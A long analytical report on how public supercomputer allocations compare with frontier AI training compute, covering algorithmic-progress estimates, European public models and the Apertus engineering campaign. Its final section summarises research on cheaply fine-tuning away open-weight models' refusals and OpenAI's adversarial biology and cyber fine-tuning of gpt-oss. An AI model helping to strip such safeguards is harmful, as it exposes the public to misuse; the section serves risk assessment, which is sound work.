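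Training compute figures for most frontier models are proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the first run of 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is therefore only the largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate, and a developer may well have done a larger one since. If the fivefold trend had continued, the largest run in October 2026 would be about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A flagship allocation would then take 5.8 years to match that run, and would currently match a model 2.4 years old.

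On the other hand, the largest training run may not produce the best model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. With F at 10^26, the flagship's wait drops to 2.5 years and the age to 1.0. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is another reason not to equate size with quality. Many people found it disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how it fed doubts about whether larger pre-training runs were still worth the money.

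The growth rate g could also fall. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Without that contribution, g would fall from 5 to about 3.6 unless developers added chips faster. The wait does not depend on g, so it would stay the same. But after enough years of slower growth, the flagship would match a model 1.8 years old instead of 1.6, because the frontier would take longer to open up the same gap in compute.

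### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

The value a = 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations that separate the effect of larger models from that of better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

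This estimate covers only pre-training and predates the recent advances in later stages of training. Newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed. The equations also falsely assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 64.

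A higher figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, C. They then assume

C = k·ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because within each family Meta applied the same recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

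Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Twelve models are a small sample for this estimate. At a = 6, a flagship allocation's wait is 2.4 years.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that works on the risks of advanced AI. For a given score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, the paper measures how fast the least training compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. Across many scores, the median decline is a factor of 16 a year and the weighted average is a factor of about 60. The flagship's wait would be 1.6 years at the median rate and 1.1 years at the weighted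 average.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such fast rates are possible. The open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. Training the newer model took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 780,000 GPU-hours, which Britain's largest compute awards would cover.

The average is much less reliable than this example. For individual scores, the yearly factor ranged from 2 to about 30,000. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which both used a lot of compute for their quality, were largely responsible for the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average fell from 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to test, including that newer developers train specifically for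 the benchmarks and that newer models use more compute when they answer. The author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The two sides also made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author predicted that a model of about the same quality would need 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a year later, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23. Under either forecast, a job that required a flagship allocation would need only 190,000 to 300,000 GPU-hours within a year.

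The newest estimate is far lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch using the published training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed to reach the same test score fell by a factor of 1.57 per year. Better data accounted for a factor of 12.0 over the period and better model designs for a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, about ten GPU-hours, and their tests were fairly easy multiple-choice questions. They left out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and anything companies have not published, so 1.57 is probably too low for large models.

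These studies disagree in large part because they measure different things. The low estimates come from pre-training and published methods. The high ones include later training stages and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Agreement between estimates can mislead for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months, but one measured pre-training, another started from the price of running open models, and the third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

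Calculating either lag requires the rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Savings from a new algorithm and from copying a stronger model both count here, which favours the higher estimates for a team that can use all current methods. In the Epoch AI essay, which reviews the literature, the best guess for all training stages together is about 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

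| Source of a | a per year | Flagship: wait | Flagship: age | Small grant: wait | Small grant: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, public recipes | 1.57 | 9.7 years | 2.1 years | 18.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
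| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The wait for a flagship allocation varies by a factor of nine across these estimates, while the age varies by a factor of less than three, because the age also depends on g, the growth of training compute, which is better known. The claim that public compute is about a year or two behind the frontier is therefore fairly well supported if it refers to the age. Forecasts of when public compute will reach today's frontier are much less well supported.

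### Methods that public teams may not have

The calculation so far assumes that a public team has the same methods as a frontier developer. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that this assumption has become less realistic. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in some detail in 2019, but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When developers don't publish new methods, the methods spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who change employers.

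If a public team's methods are d years behind, the wait grows by d years. The age grows by only d·ln(a)/ln(g·a) years, because the team misses only the algorithmic part of those d years of frontier progress. With a = 3 and g = 5, a one-year lag in methods raises the flagship's wait from 4.0 to 5.0 years and its age from 1.6 to 2.0 years.

Private data may be a larger obstacle than private algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and Patel and Han's small experiments suggest the same. Public teams can download well-filtered web text, but not the expert-written examples and practice tasks on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI.

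### Gains that depend on scale

The proportion of compute that a new method saves can also grow with scale, which a single value of a does not allow for. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another, with the Transformer, the design used in current language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most other improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and their savings did not grow with scale.

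They extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, methods developed from 2012 to 2023 together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year, and 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the reduction over the whole period might be only a factor of 20. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones.

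This matters less for public grants than it first appears to. A run of 10^16 FLOP takes one chip about half a minute. Even the small grant is nearly eight times larger than the size at which the researchers estimated the full factor of 3,360, so its holder should get most of the benefit of those improvements. The concern is future methods that help only at 10^26 FLOP. They would improve the frontier without reducing the compute needed to match it at the 10^23 scale, so the wait would be longer than the formula gives.

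The evidence is also thin, since the models had at most 29 million parameters and the researchers extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. They also warn that measured progress depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, modern Transformers seem to improve exponentially as they grow, but compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant advantage of about a factor of two. Rapid past progress therefore does not guarantee that the compute needed to match today's models will fall at the same rate, which makes the wait harder to estimate.

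### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This stage has changed what developers gain from extra compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from later training. If that is right, comparing pre-training runs would have shown no progress at OpenAI over those months, even though its models improved greatly.

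Epoch AI cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave about a tenfold saving in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. A public team that can reproduce the technique gets that saving too, which at a = 3 is equivalent to 2.1 years of waiting.

However, reasoning models save on training partly by spending more on each answer. The smaller Qwen model mentioned above cost more to use than the larger one it beat, because its price per token was similar and it produced many more tokens. A grant just large enough to train such a model leaves nothing to run it with. How much this matters depends on the task. The author argued in the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* discussion that inference is cheap compared with the budgets of many bad actors, and cited a study in which a working software exploit cost about $24.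 The critic replied that the cost is high enough to matter for the most difficult tasks current models can manage. The author is probably right about a single attack, but an operation that runs many copies for months could easily spend more on inference than on training.

### Distillation and open-weight starting points

Distillation can shorten the wait by years. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with only 3% of the training compute. At a = 3, that 33-fold saving would cut the flagship's wait by 3.2 years, from 4.0 years to about ten months. BERT was tiny by current standards, and the same ratio may not hold for a frontier model. Still, companies that train open-weight models at roughly flagship scale trail the best closed models by only four to eight months, well below the 1.6 years that the formula gives at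 a = 3, and distillation is one plausible reason.

The saving from distillation arises partly because the copy's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Leaving it out is correct when assessing who can build what, because someone else has already done that training. But a team needs access to the stronger model's outputs, which its developer can refuse or limit. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without providing a way to surpass the model it copies. In the formula, combining a separate saving for distillation with the MIRI values of a would count distillation twice, because those values already include distilled models.

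Starting from an open-weight model shortens the wait even more. Anyone who downloads one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as several recent ones used, is 4.19 years from Grok 4's performance at a = 3, even without a grant. If we assume that further training simply adds to that total, the small grant raises it by 2% and shortens the wait by about a week, to 4.17 years. The 7.8-year wait in the first table applies only to a team that trains from scratch.

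Simple addition is a fair approximation when the aim is a better general model. It fails when a team spends the whole grant on one subject that the original developer neglected or deliberately removed, because 10^23 FLOP of training on biology or malware data could change the model's abilities in that area far more than one would expect from the 2% figure. Neither formula can estimate this change, because both assume the team wants to match the frontier at everything.

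## Models trained on public supercomputers compared with the frontier

Researchers have trained general language models on public supercomputers for several years, and their results can be used to check the calculated lags. In July 2022, the BigScience project released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 366 billion tokens using the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Training took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Google's PaLM, the largest known training run at the time, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.5 times as much. By September 2025, when the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, the largest known run had used 79 times as much compute as Apertus.

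### The gap in compute since 2022

The table below applies the same rule to other general models. All were trained on public machines except LLM-jp-3, which Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained on commercial cloud machines with government money.

| Model and release | Machine | GPU-hours | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | FLOP | Largest known run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
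| BLOOM, July 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 1.1 million | 176 | 0.37 | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 |
| Fugaku-LLM, May 2024 | Fugaku, Japan | no GPUs | 13 | 0.38 | 3.0 × 10^22 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 1,700 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B, December 2024 | rented cloud, Japan | – | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 23 |
| TildeOpen 30B, September 2025 | LUMI, Finland | 1.5 million | 30 | 2 | 3.6 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1,400 |
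| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | over 6 million | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 79 |
| EuroLLM-22B, December 2025 | MareNostrum 5, Spain | part of 1.68 million | 22.6 | 4 | 5.4 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 920 |
| Prelude 9B, December 2026 | Leonardo, Italy | – | 9 | 10 | 5.4 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 930 |

GPU-hours are a poor guide to how much training took place. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tilde, a Latvian company, used about 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI's AMD chips. That works out at 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour, a quarter of what the Swiss got from their newer Nvidia chips. EuroLLM's 1.68 million GPU-hours covered models of three sizes (Martins, 2025, *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*), so the largest model used only some of those hours.

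Apertus 1.5 has no row of its own. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes it as an update that adds images, audio and better reasoning, and gives no compute total. The original training run probably still accounts for most of its compute.

India's programme has paid for more compute than any model in the table used. Sarvam's subsidized allocation, estimated earlier at 16 million GPU-hours, would be enough for one training run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1/31 of Grok 4's training compute. Sarvam's actual runs have probably been much smaller. In February 2026 it released a model with 105 billion parameters that uses about a tenth of them on each token. Training such a model on as many tokens as Apertus was trained on would take around 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

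Training compute grew by a factor of 16 from BLOOM to Apertus, or about 2.4 times a year. It grew by a factor of 200 from PaLM to Grok 4, or about 5 times a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. The ratio of frontier to public compute therefore rose from about 6 to about 80, if we take the largest public run at each date. But two endpoints are weak evidence of a trend, and LLM-jp-3 was within a factor of 23 of the frontier only nine months before Apertus. Four of the seven public models were behind the frontier by a factor of more than 900.

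The growth in the compute gap also depends on which frontier model we choose. PaLM was both the largest known training run of its time and one of the best models. In 2025, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with around a fifth of the compute. Compared with GPT-5, Apertus would be behind by a factor of 16, and the gap would have grown by a factor of 2.4 since BLOOM, instead of the factor of 12 we get with Grok 4.

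The seven models are a small, selective sample. The table omits models such as Spain's ALIA-40B and Portugal's Amalia, whose developers had €5.5 million of EU recovery funds and access to MareNostrum 5, according to The News International's *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty*. It would also miss failed runs and models that developers kept private. Frontier developers now rarely publish model sizes and token counts, and any undisclosed larger run would mean the recent ratios are too low. The 2022 ratio would not change, because Google published these figures for PaLM.

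The ratios also reflect public teams' choices. Imanol Schlag, a leader of Apertus, says in EPFL's announcement that the project is not about competing with private companies' frontier models. The Nvidia partition the team used on Alps has 10,752 chips. Running all of them at the Apertus rate for a year would deliver 94 million GPU-hours, or 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within a factor of six of Grok 4's training compute. No government has devoted a whole national machine to one language model for a year, but the hardware in a single public centre would allow a much larger run than any in the table.

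### Scores against closed and open models

GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) lists 26.8% for its own model and 21.4% for Apertus, so neither clearly beats chance. OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, and Google reported about 92% for Gemini 3 Pro, released a month before EuroLLM-22B. The companies let their models reason at length before answering and the European researchers did not, but that explains only part of the gap.

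MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, has been in use longer, so it allows comparison with older models. Apertus scored 67.9%, while PaLM had scored 69% in April 2022 and GPT-4 86% in March 2023. By this measure, Apertus was more than three years behind the best closed models, about twice the 1.6 years that the formula gave for an allocation of its size. The formula assumes equal methods, data and aims, but Apertus differed from them in all three, and its team trained it on text in over a thousand languages.

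For misuse, the more important comparison is with models that anyone can download. The EuroLLM team ran the same tests on several:

| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 67.9 | 21.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.8 | 26.8 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 80.1 | 36.0 | 85.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.4 | 47.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
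| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.6 | 46.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B-A3B | 85.0 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 75.0 |

A shortage of chips can't explain why Apertus scored lower than Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen model. Llama is the closest comparison because it has as many parameters as Apertus and Meta trained it on about as many tokens, so the two models took nearly the same pre-training compute. Llama came out nine months earlier and scored 17 points higher on knowledge and 27 points higher on coding. Qwen did better still with about an eighth of the compute, partly because Alibaba trained it on outputs from its larger models.

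The gap to the best free model was probably wider than the table shows. The EuroLLM team chose rivals of similar size, which excluded the largest open-weight models, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in all of them. The team also used other language models to judge the answers, which adds some noise. However, it was testing its own model and had no reason to favor Meta's or Alibaba's.

Full openness does not seem to explain the two European models' lower scores. OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, also comes with its training data and code, and it beats both of them on every test in the table. It is much worse at European languages, however. On one set of translation tests covering the EU's official languages, OLMo scored 57.2, EuroLLM-22B 80.9 and Apertus 82.0.

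Language ability is the main thing that models trained on public supercomputers have added to what people can download. EuroLLM-22B roughly equals Google's Gemma-3-27B at translation, although it is ten points behind on knowledge questions in the same languages. Human reviewers found that TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer errors per 100 words than the older Gemma 2 in some smaller languages. That might help a fraudster write convincing messages in Latvian, but someone who needs help with a pathogen or a software exploit would do better with a stronger free model.

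BLOOM was different because no other model of its size was open to everyone when it came out. Meta gave its similarly large OPT-175B only to approved researchers. A public grant had therefore made something new freely available, at least in size. Public models could matter in this way again if companies stopped publishing theirs. The French cloud company OVHcloud, which trained its small Olala model on Jean Zay and other European supercomputers, cites this possibility as a reason for building its own, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. But the older company models would still be available to download, so a public team would have to surpass them before it added any general capability.

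### How the Swiss trained Apertus

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Apertus campaign from the supercomputing centre's point of view. Preparation began in 2024. Pre-training ran from March to early August 2025, first for the 70-billion-parameter model and then for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's production run took about three months on up to 4,096 chips, and the team finished the later training stages in time for release in early September.

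Before training began, team members checked which websites had opted out of AI training by downloading the files in which sites state their rules for automated visitors. They sent so many requests that outside internet providers received alerts for what looked like an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, every other scientist using the machine could have lost access to outside services. The centre has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

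Storage caused much of the early trouble. The 63 terabytes of training text were on a disk system that the whole centre shared, so other people's jobs could slow the run down without warning. Engineers moved the text to faster solid-state storage and kept the disks for large backups of the model. Some of the problems came back with the 8-billion-parameter model, which put more load on the storage because it processed text faster, even though it used fewer chips.

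A less obvious fault in the network made performance fall in tests as the number of chips rose. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange results constantly, and each step waits for the slowest exchange. The engineers and their suppliers traced the fault to small control messages that travelled in the same traffic class as ordinary data and got stuck behind it when the network was busy. Their fix is now part of the network software's public release. Mismatched versions of other communication software had also made the run unstable.

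Faults in drivers and the operating system were the hardest to predict. One bug in the Linux kernel frequently crashed machines during long jobs. Linux developers had patched it in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had approved for Alps still contained it, so the engineers wrote a workaround into the Nvidia driver. Another fault left cached files in the chips' own memory, which then ran out during training. The centre began clearing these files before each job and rejecting any machine with less than 90% of its chip memory free. A third bug, in Nvidia's software for compiling code, made jobs of this size almost certain to crash at startup.

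Since some failures were inevitable, the team saved the model every 250 steps. It chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula:

interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time, but saving them less often means each crash loses more work. At 16.8 million tokens per step and 723 tokens per second on each GPU, the 250 steps between saves took about 1,600 GPU-hours. A crash just before a save could therefore lose about a sixth of a British Gateway award.

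Once the fixes were in place, the run was efficient. At 723 tokens per second per chip, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.8 million GPU-hours, and the whole production run used just over 6 million. The project seems to have lost more to the failures in engineers' time and test runs than in production hours.

### What limits a public team besides chips

The Apertus account suggests that a flagship allocation is of little use without specialist engineers. The centre's staff diagnosed faults in nine layers of software and hardware, wrote new code for one of the model's basic mathematical operations, and worked with engineers from Nvidia, which supplied the chips, and HPE, which supplied the machine. Without such support, a team given the same 6 million hours might have lost many of them to crashes. This barrier is lower for the next team because several of the fixes are now in standard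 software and the Swiss have published their training code.

The need for help also makes a large run hard to hide. Screens around the centre's offices displayed the progress of Apertus, and engineers monitored its speed for months. A group that wanted to train a dangerous model of this size on Alps would have had to mislead the engineers who kept it running. But the engineers might not have known what was in the training data, and a job on eight chips would have attracted much less attention.

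Data is a second constraint. The Swiss used only openly available text and removed sites that had opted out. *Apertus* reports that their training method also strongly discourages the model from reciting its sources. Tilde found only 9.8 billion tokens of usable Latvian, compared with 397 billion of English, so it repeated text in smaller languages up to about 2.4 times.

EuroLLM's developers filled gaps in their training data with mathematics problems and sample answers written by open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and others, and used further models to select the best ones. This is a cheap way to improve a model, but a model trained on the output of freely available models is unlikely to surpass them by much.

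Access to a shared machine also depends on what else the centre needs it for. Apertus competed for time with work on entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, and a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling. The centre could move chips between projects, so it was able to speed up Apertus before the deadline and guarantee it some progress while other work occupied most of the machine. Martins, who leads EuroLLM, complains of long queues and of time limits that force frequent restarts, and says that grant applications take six months to review. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest frontier run more than doubles in that time.

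The stages after pre-training may be the biggest weakness. EuroLLM's developers improved their instruction data and retrained from a similar base model, which raised the 22-billion-parameter model's coding score from 43.1 to 53.9 without a larger pre-training run. Frontier developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which is harder to run on a public machine because many copies of the model have to produce answers while training continues. The software was immature, and preparing one new version for Alps could take 8 to 10 hours.

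One fault that Coles and colleagues found in this stage shows why methods that work in a small laboratory can fail on a large machine. Programs on the same computer sometimes picked the same connection number by accident. The chance was only about 0.6% on a small scale, but if it applies independently to each of 256 computers, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 ≈ 79%

The centre's own figure was 78%. One collision was enough to stop the job, so long runs were impractical until the engineers fixed it.

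### Larger European grants

In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a consortium building open models for all the EU's official languages, announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours across LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5. That would be 10^25 FLOP at the Apertus rate per GPU-hour, or 2.4 × 10^24 at Tilde's rate on LUMI. The grant therefore provides enough compute for between 0.4 and 1.6 Apertus training runs, depending on the mix of machines. xAI's Colossus, at its March 2025 size, would have supplied the same number of GPU-hours in about two days.

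Three months later, the project's coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University, said in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that challenges remained, especially in "securing more compute for creating the final models." A project leader has an interest in asking for more, but developing a model does involve much more than one final run. During its first year, the consortium trained a range of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best mix of languages. Each took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so eleven of them used as much compute as the whole pre-training run of Prelude 9B.

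The OpenEuroLLM consortium released Prelude, its first official model, on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*). One of the partners had expected the first models in the autumn (AI Sweden, 2026, *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty*). OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the model as broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size. This first release has no safeguards and cannot hold a conversation. The missing safeguards would be a bigger concern if Prelude were stronger than the models people could already download.

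The EuroLLM team has another 2 million GPU-hours on Jupiter to add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh. In June 2026, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*. EuroHPC's four main AI machines have roughly 54,000 chips in total, so that share might be about 12 million GPU-hours, or at most 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

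The Commission calls EUROPA's 400-billion-parameter model a frontier model, but parameter count is a poor measure of whether a model is at the frontier. BLOOM had 2.5 times as many parameters as Apertus but used a sixteenth of the training compute. If EUROPA's model used all its parameters on every token, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would cover only 5 trillion training tokens, a third as many as Apertus had. The consortium plans a design that activates only some parameters at a time, and with a tenth of them active, the same compute would cover 50 trillion tokens. The run would still use only about a fortieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

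### Scientific models

In the sciences, a public allocation can be large enough for leading work. Part of ProtTrans, an influential family of protein models from 2020, was trained on Summit, a US government supercomputer. Training AlphaFold would fit within a British Gateway award. Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to around 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Apertus run. A flagship allocation the size of the Apertus run would therefore be enough to train a leading biological model, if the team had the data and the biologists, but would leave a general language model about 80 times short of the largest known run. As noted earlier, the biological model may also have no free equivalent. Comparing its compute with Grok 4's would greatly understate how advanced it was.

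## Experiments on the compute cost of making open models hazardous

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can make it more dangerous in two ways. Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a user can remove these refusals with further training, which exposes capabilities the model already has. A user can also train the model on a hazardous subject to add new capabilities. Removing refusals takes almost no compute. Adding a capability can take anywhere from a few GPU-hours to hundreds of thousands, depending on the capability and on whether the developer kept the subject out of the original training data.

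### Removing refusals

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to remove the safety training from several versions of Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Afterwards, the 70-billion-parameter version refused about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability. At SemiAnalysis's composite price for an H100 at the time, $200 would have bought about 30 GPU-hours.

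Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported the same result for Llama 3 70B after 45 minutes on one A100 chip, for less than $2.50. According to the paper, the compute needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The retraining produces a file of under 100 megabytes that other people can apply to their own copies of the model, so only one person has to retrain it.

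Developers have since proposed dozens of defences, and the published tests of them are discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, with 40 attempts for each pairing of model and attack. They kept only attempts that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and each model's highest score for harmful compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

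Hossain and colleagues' main tests covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. If each attempt took the five minutes that *Badllama 3* reports for a model of that size, all 360 attempts on one model would take 30 hours on a single A100. The smallest British award provides hundreds of times that much compute.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need even this much compute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A compute grant adds no risk where such a version is already available.

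Honest users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and co-authors found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training a model on harmless data made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, although the effect was smaller than with deliberate tampering. A university team that adapts a model for chemistry or law and publishes the result may therefore release something less safe than what it downloaded. Such a release adds little risk, however, while deliberately altered versions of similar models are freely available.

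### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. At about $2.80 per GPU-hour, $1 million to $10 million buys roughly 360,000 to 3.6 million GPU-hours, which falls in the large and flagship tiers. The budget is an assumption, and the paper doesn't say how much compute the experiments used.

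The researchers worked on the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity.

In biology, the researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest closed models at the time. The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than a leading open-weight model, DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It beat the researchers' human expert baseline on long written answers but fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory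 protocols, even though the team had built training data for that task.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. Removing refusals takes little compute, and a browser can be added without training, although the team did train the model to use it better. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a large amount of compute added much biological skill.

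Training for cybersecurity achieved even less. The team used 264 hacking challenges of the kind set in student and public competitions. On a separate set of professional challenges, the score rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required several steps in sequence, every version scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up too early, and the original model had already had extensive training in those areas. Repeated attempts helped, but the researchers estimated that it would take 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live network so many failures would attract attention.

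Among open models, the altered gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, by small margins. The comparison favors it, because the team did not give the other models the same hostile training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

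OpenAI was testing its own product and used the results to justify releasing it, although it published enough detail for readers to see the tests' weaknesses. The training datasets were small and left out important skills, such as finding previously unknown flaws in real software. The team tried only simple tools around the model and didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had removed before training. Wallace and colleagues list these technical limits as reasons a determined attacker might do better.

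The comparison with o3 is also out of date, because open models such as Kimi K2.6 now perform about as well as closed models newer than o3. An attacker who repeated OpenAI's experiment today would start from a much stronger model, and the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity might matter less. The experiment measured how much extra training could add to one model in 2025, so it does not show the most that people could do with open models in late 2026.

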